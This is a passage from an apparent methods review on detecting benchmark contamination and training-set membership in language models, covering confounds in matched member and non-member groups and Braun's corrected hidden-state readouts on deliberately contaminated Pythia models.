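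Even their matched result may partly reflect a difference between the groups other than membership. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data, which could remove texts with stock phrases from that group only. Their text-only classifier counts words but ignores their order, so it might miss this difference. Running the same methods on a model trained on neither group would help settle whether the difference affects the result.

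### Hidden states under stricter controls

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applied these controls to linear readouts of hidden states, to detect whether a language model had trained on the questions in a test of its abilities. Braun notes that an earlier readout of this kind had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models deliberately trained on some test questions, with groups from the same source, its AUC was only 0.540 when the questions appeared once in training and 0.519 when they appeared twice.

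Braun fits the readout to codes taken before the model receives the answer. A code that includes the answer may reflect the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model usually does better on questions it has trained on, so a readout fitted to such codes could detect this improvement instead of a separate trace of memory.

Braun then measures how the readout's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Some of this change occurs because ordinary differences in wording are easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun estimates this part from control groups whose texts are about equally easy to tell apart, and subtracts it. In simulations, the corrected test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy of one to two points between the input and the best layer.

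On real Pythia models, the correction was much less reliable. Braun repeated the estimate with different splits of the data in four audits of deliberately contaminated models, and the estimates varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation the test allowed for. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which seemed to be strong evidence of training on the questions. Including the correction's uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

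None of Braun's comparisons showed reliable evidence of membership, even in the models deliberately trained on the test questions. The readout may have missed a weak signal, or one or two exposures may leave no trace that a linear readout can detect.
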